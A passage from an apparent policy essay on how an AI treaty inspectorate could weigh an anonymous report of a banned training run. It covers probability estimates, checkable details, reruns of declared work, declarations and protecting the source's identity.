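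Next the inspectors list the possible explanations for the report and estimate how likely each one is. For example, they might give a 20% chance that the report is true, 40% that it comes from a real employee who has a grudge or has mistaken several permitted runs for one banned run, and 40% that a rival government planted the story. They then ask the writer for details they can check.

| Detail to ask for | What could check it | What a match would show |
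|---|---|---|
| When work in the hall stopped unexpectedly in March | The inspectorate's own power measurements | The writer was there or has seen the logs |
| Which customer the laboratory named in its records | The declaration | The writer has seen the records |
| How the chips were connected | Network measurements or a visit | The chips could have trained a model, which needs much faster connections than answering queries does |
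| Where the finished model is stored | A visit | The banned model may exist |

Suppose the power measurements show a four-hour stoppage on 9 March that nobody has made public, and the writer correctly describes it. An employee might remember it 80% of the time, whether or not the allegation was true. A rival government without access to the laboratory's logs might describe it correctly 10% of the time. The chance that the report was planted falls from 40% to 8%, but the chance that it is true rises only to 31%. The chance that it came from a mistaken or spiteful employee is now 62%, because such an employee would remember the stoppage too. Similarly, a neighbour with a grudge could have written the letter about Lance and Sue Gates.

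So the inspectors need a test of the alleged run itself. Under the draft treaty, they could rerun some of the work that the laboratory declared. If the chips really answered customers' queries in March, the same model should give the same answers to the stored queries. Suppose the rerun has a 70% chance of finding a mismatch if the banned run took place and a 5% chance if it did not. A mismatch would raise the probability that the report is true to 86%, and a complete match would lower it to 12%.

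This test also lets the inspectors rely less on knowing who wrote the message. If the rival government had stolen the laboratory's logs, it could have described the stoppage as well as an employee could, and the report's probability would have stayed at 20%. A mismatch would still raise that probability to 78%.

The test only works if the laboratory has kept the queries. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might store such data for only a few days to protect their customers' privacy. If an employee took two months to find the courage to write, the data would already have been deleted. They calculate that storage would add roughly 0.01% to the cost of processing the data, so privacy is the main argument against keeping it longer.

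### Question, inspection or finding

With the report at 20%, the inspectors should check the records they already hold, which alerts nobody. At 31% they have enough to ask the laboratory for clarification, but a question about that hall in March would warn a guilty laboratory and might expose the writer. They could hide that question among routine ones about several halls and months. They could also select more of the hall's work to rerun, which Baker and colleagues call a focused investigation.

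With the probability of a violation at 86%, the mismatch would justify an inspection, which might include a search for the stored model and interviews with staff who were on duty. A finding that the state had broken the treaty would need more evidence, because on these figures it would be wrong about one time in seven, and the figures are guesses. Before making a finding, the inspectors should have evidence they can show other states, such as the model itself, and should give the accused state a chance to reply. They can then leave the anonymous message out of the finding, as Hans Blix's approach in Iraq would have required.

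The choice is harder if the writer says the run is still under way. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let inspectors demand that the laboratory switch off its chips during the investigation. A government could then disrupt a rival's AI industry for days with one well-written false message. I would therefore be reluctant to allow a shutdown on a report graded F3, however alarming, unless the inspectors' own measurements showed some sign of the run.

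### Whether declarations supply enough known facts

An AI inspectorate might have far more facts for testing a source than an intelligence service usually does. The draft treaty would give it continuous records of power use and network traffic, and declarations of the work done. It would also know where new chips had gone, partly from a small number of manufacturers that a cheating laboratory could not easily control. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. In Iraq, similar records from foreign suppliers exposed the biological weapons programme.

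Baker and colleagues would also let employees check the declarations. A jointly supervised computer would show employees the claims about their own work without letting the inspectors read them. The employees could then tell the inspectors whether the claims were true. Even an engineer who hadn't noticed a violation could help, for example by reporting that a project he or she spent March on was missing from the declaration.

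The argument against relying on declarations is that the accused state writes them. If a source disagrees with a declaration, either could be wrong, so a declaration is not a known fact in the way that a satellite photograph is. The state could use its declarations to prepare a false whistleblower, then embarrass the inspectorate when the accusation collapsed. Plans to protect trade secrets would also leave inspectors with fewer facts. In some designs, the monitoring equipment would show only whether a laboratory had complied, so inspectors would not see an unexpected stoppage and could not ask about it.

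A hidden data centre would have no declaration, so inspectors would have to compare the source's account with satellite images, electricity supply and chip sales. But a hidden site would have more kinds of witness, such as builders, guards, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants.

Declarations are therefore enough to test whether someone works at a declared site, but they are little help in determining whether the site broke the rules. Inspectors need their own measurements for that, but Baker and colleagues think clever laboratories could probably still get around today's technical methods.

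### Whether the inspectorate should know who the source is

Inspectors who know a source's name can check that the person works where they claim to and understands the equipment. They can also notice when two reports came from the same person. It is hard to arrange asylum or a reward for someone anonymous. Baker and colleagues recognise that rewards could encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the claim.

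But keeping the source's name would be dangerous. Many UN inspectors in Iraq reported to their own governments, and staff at an AI inspectorate might do the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that the researchers who matter most to advanced AI probably number in the hundreds, so even a job title and a month could identify someone. If employees think their names will leak, the inspectorate may hear only from people with nothing to lose, who may not be the best informed.

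The inspectorate could get some of the benefits of knowing a source's name without holding it. For example, inspectors could give a sealed random code to every employee who made one of the regular visits. A later anonymous message containing a code would very probably come from an employee or someone close to one, and inspectors could tell that two messages with the same code came from one source. The protection would be imperfect, because an employer might force staff to hand over their codes.

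An anonymous report should be enough to start the checks in the case above, because the later steps depend on evidence the inspectors gather themselves. Inspectors need a name when the source's own account is the main evidence, as it might be for a meeting at which officials ordered a violation. Even then, the inspectorate could limit the name to one or two people, and it should ask the source before telling anyone else. If the source refuses, inspectors should treat the account only as a lead.
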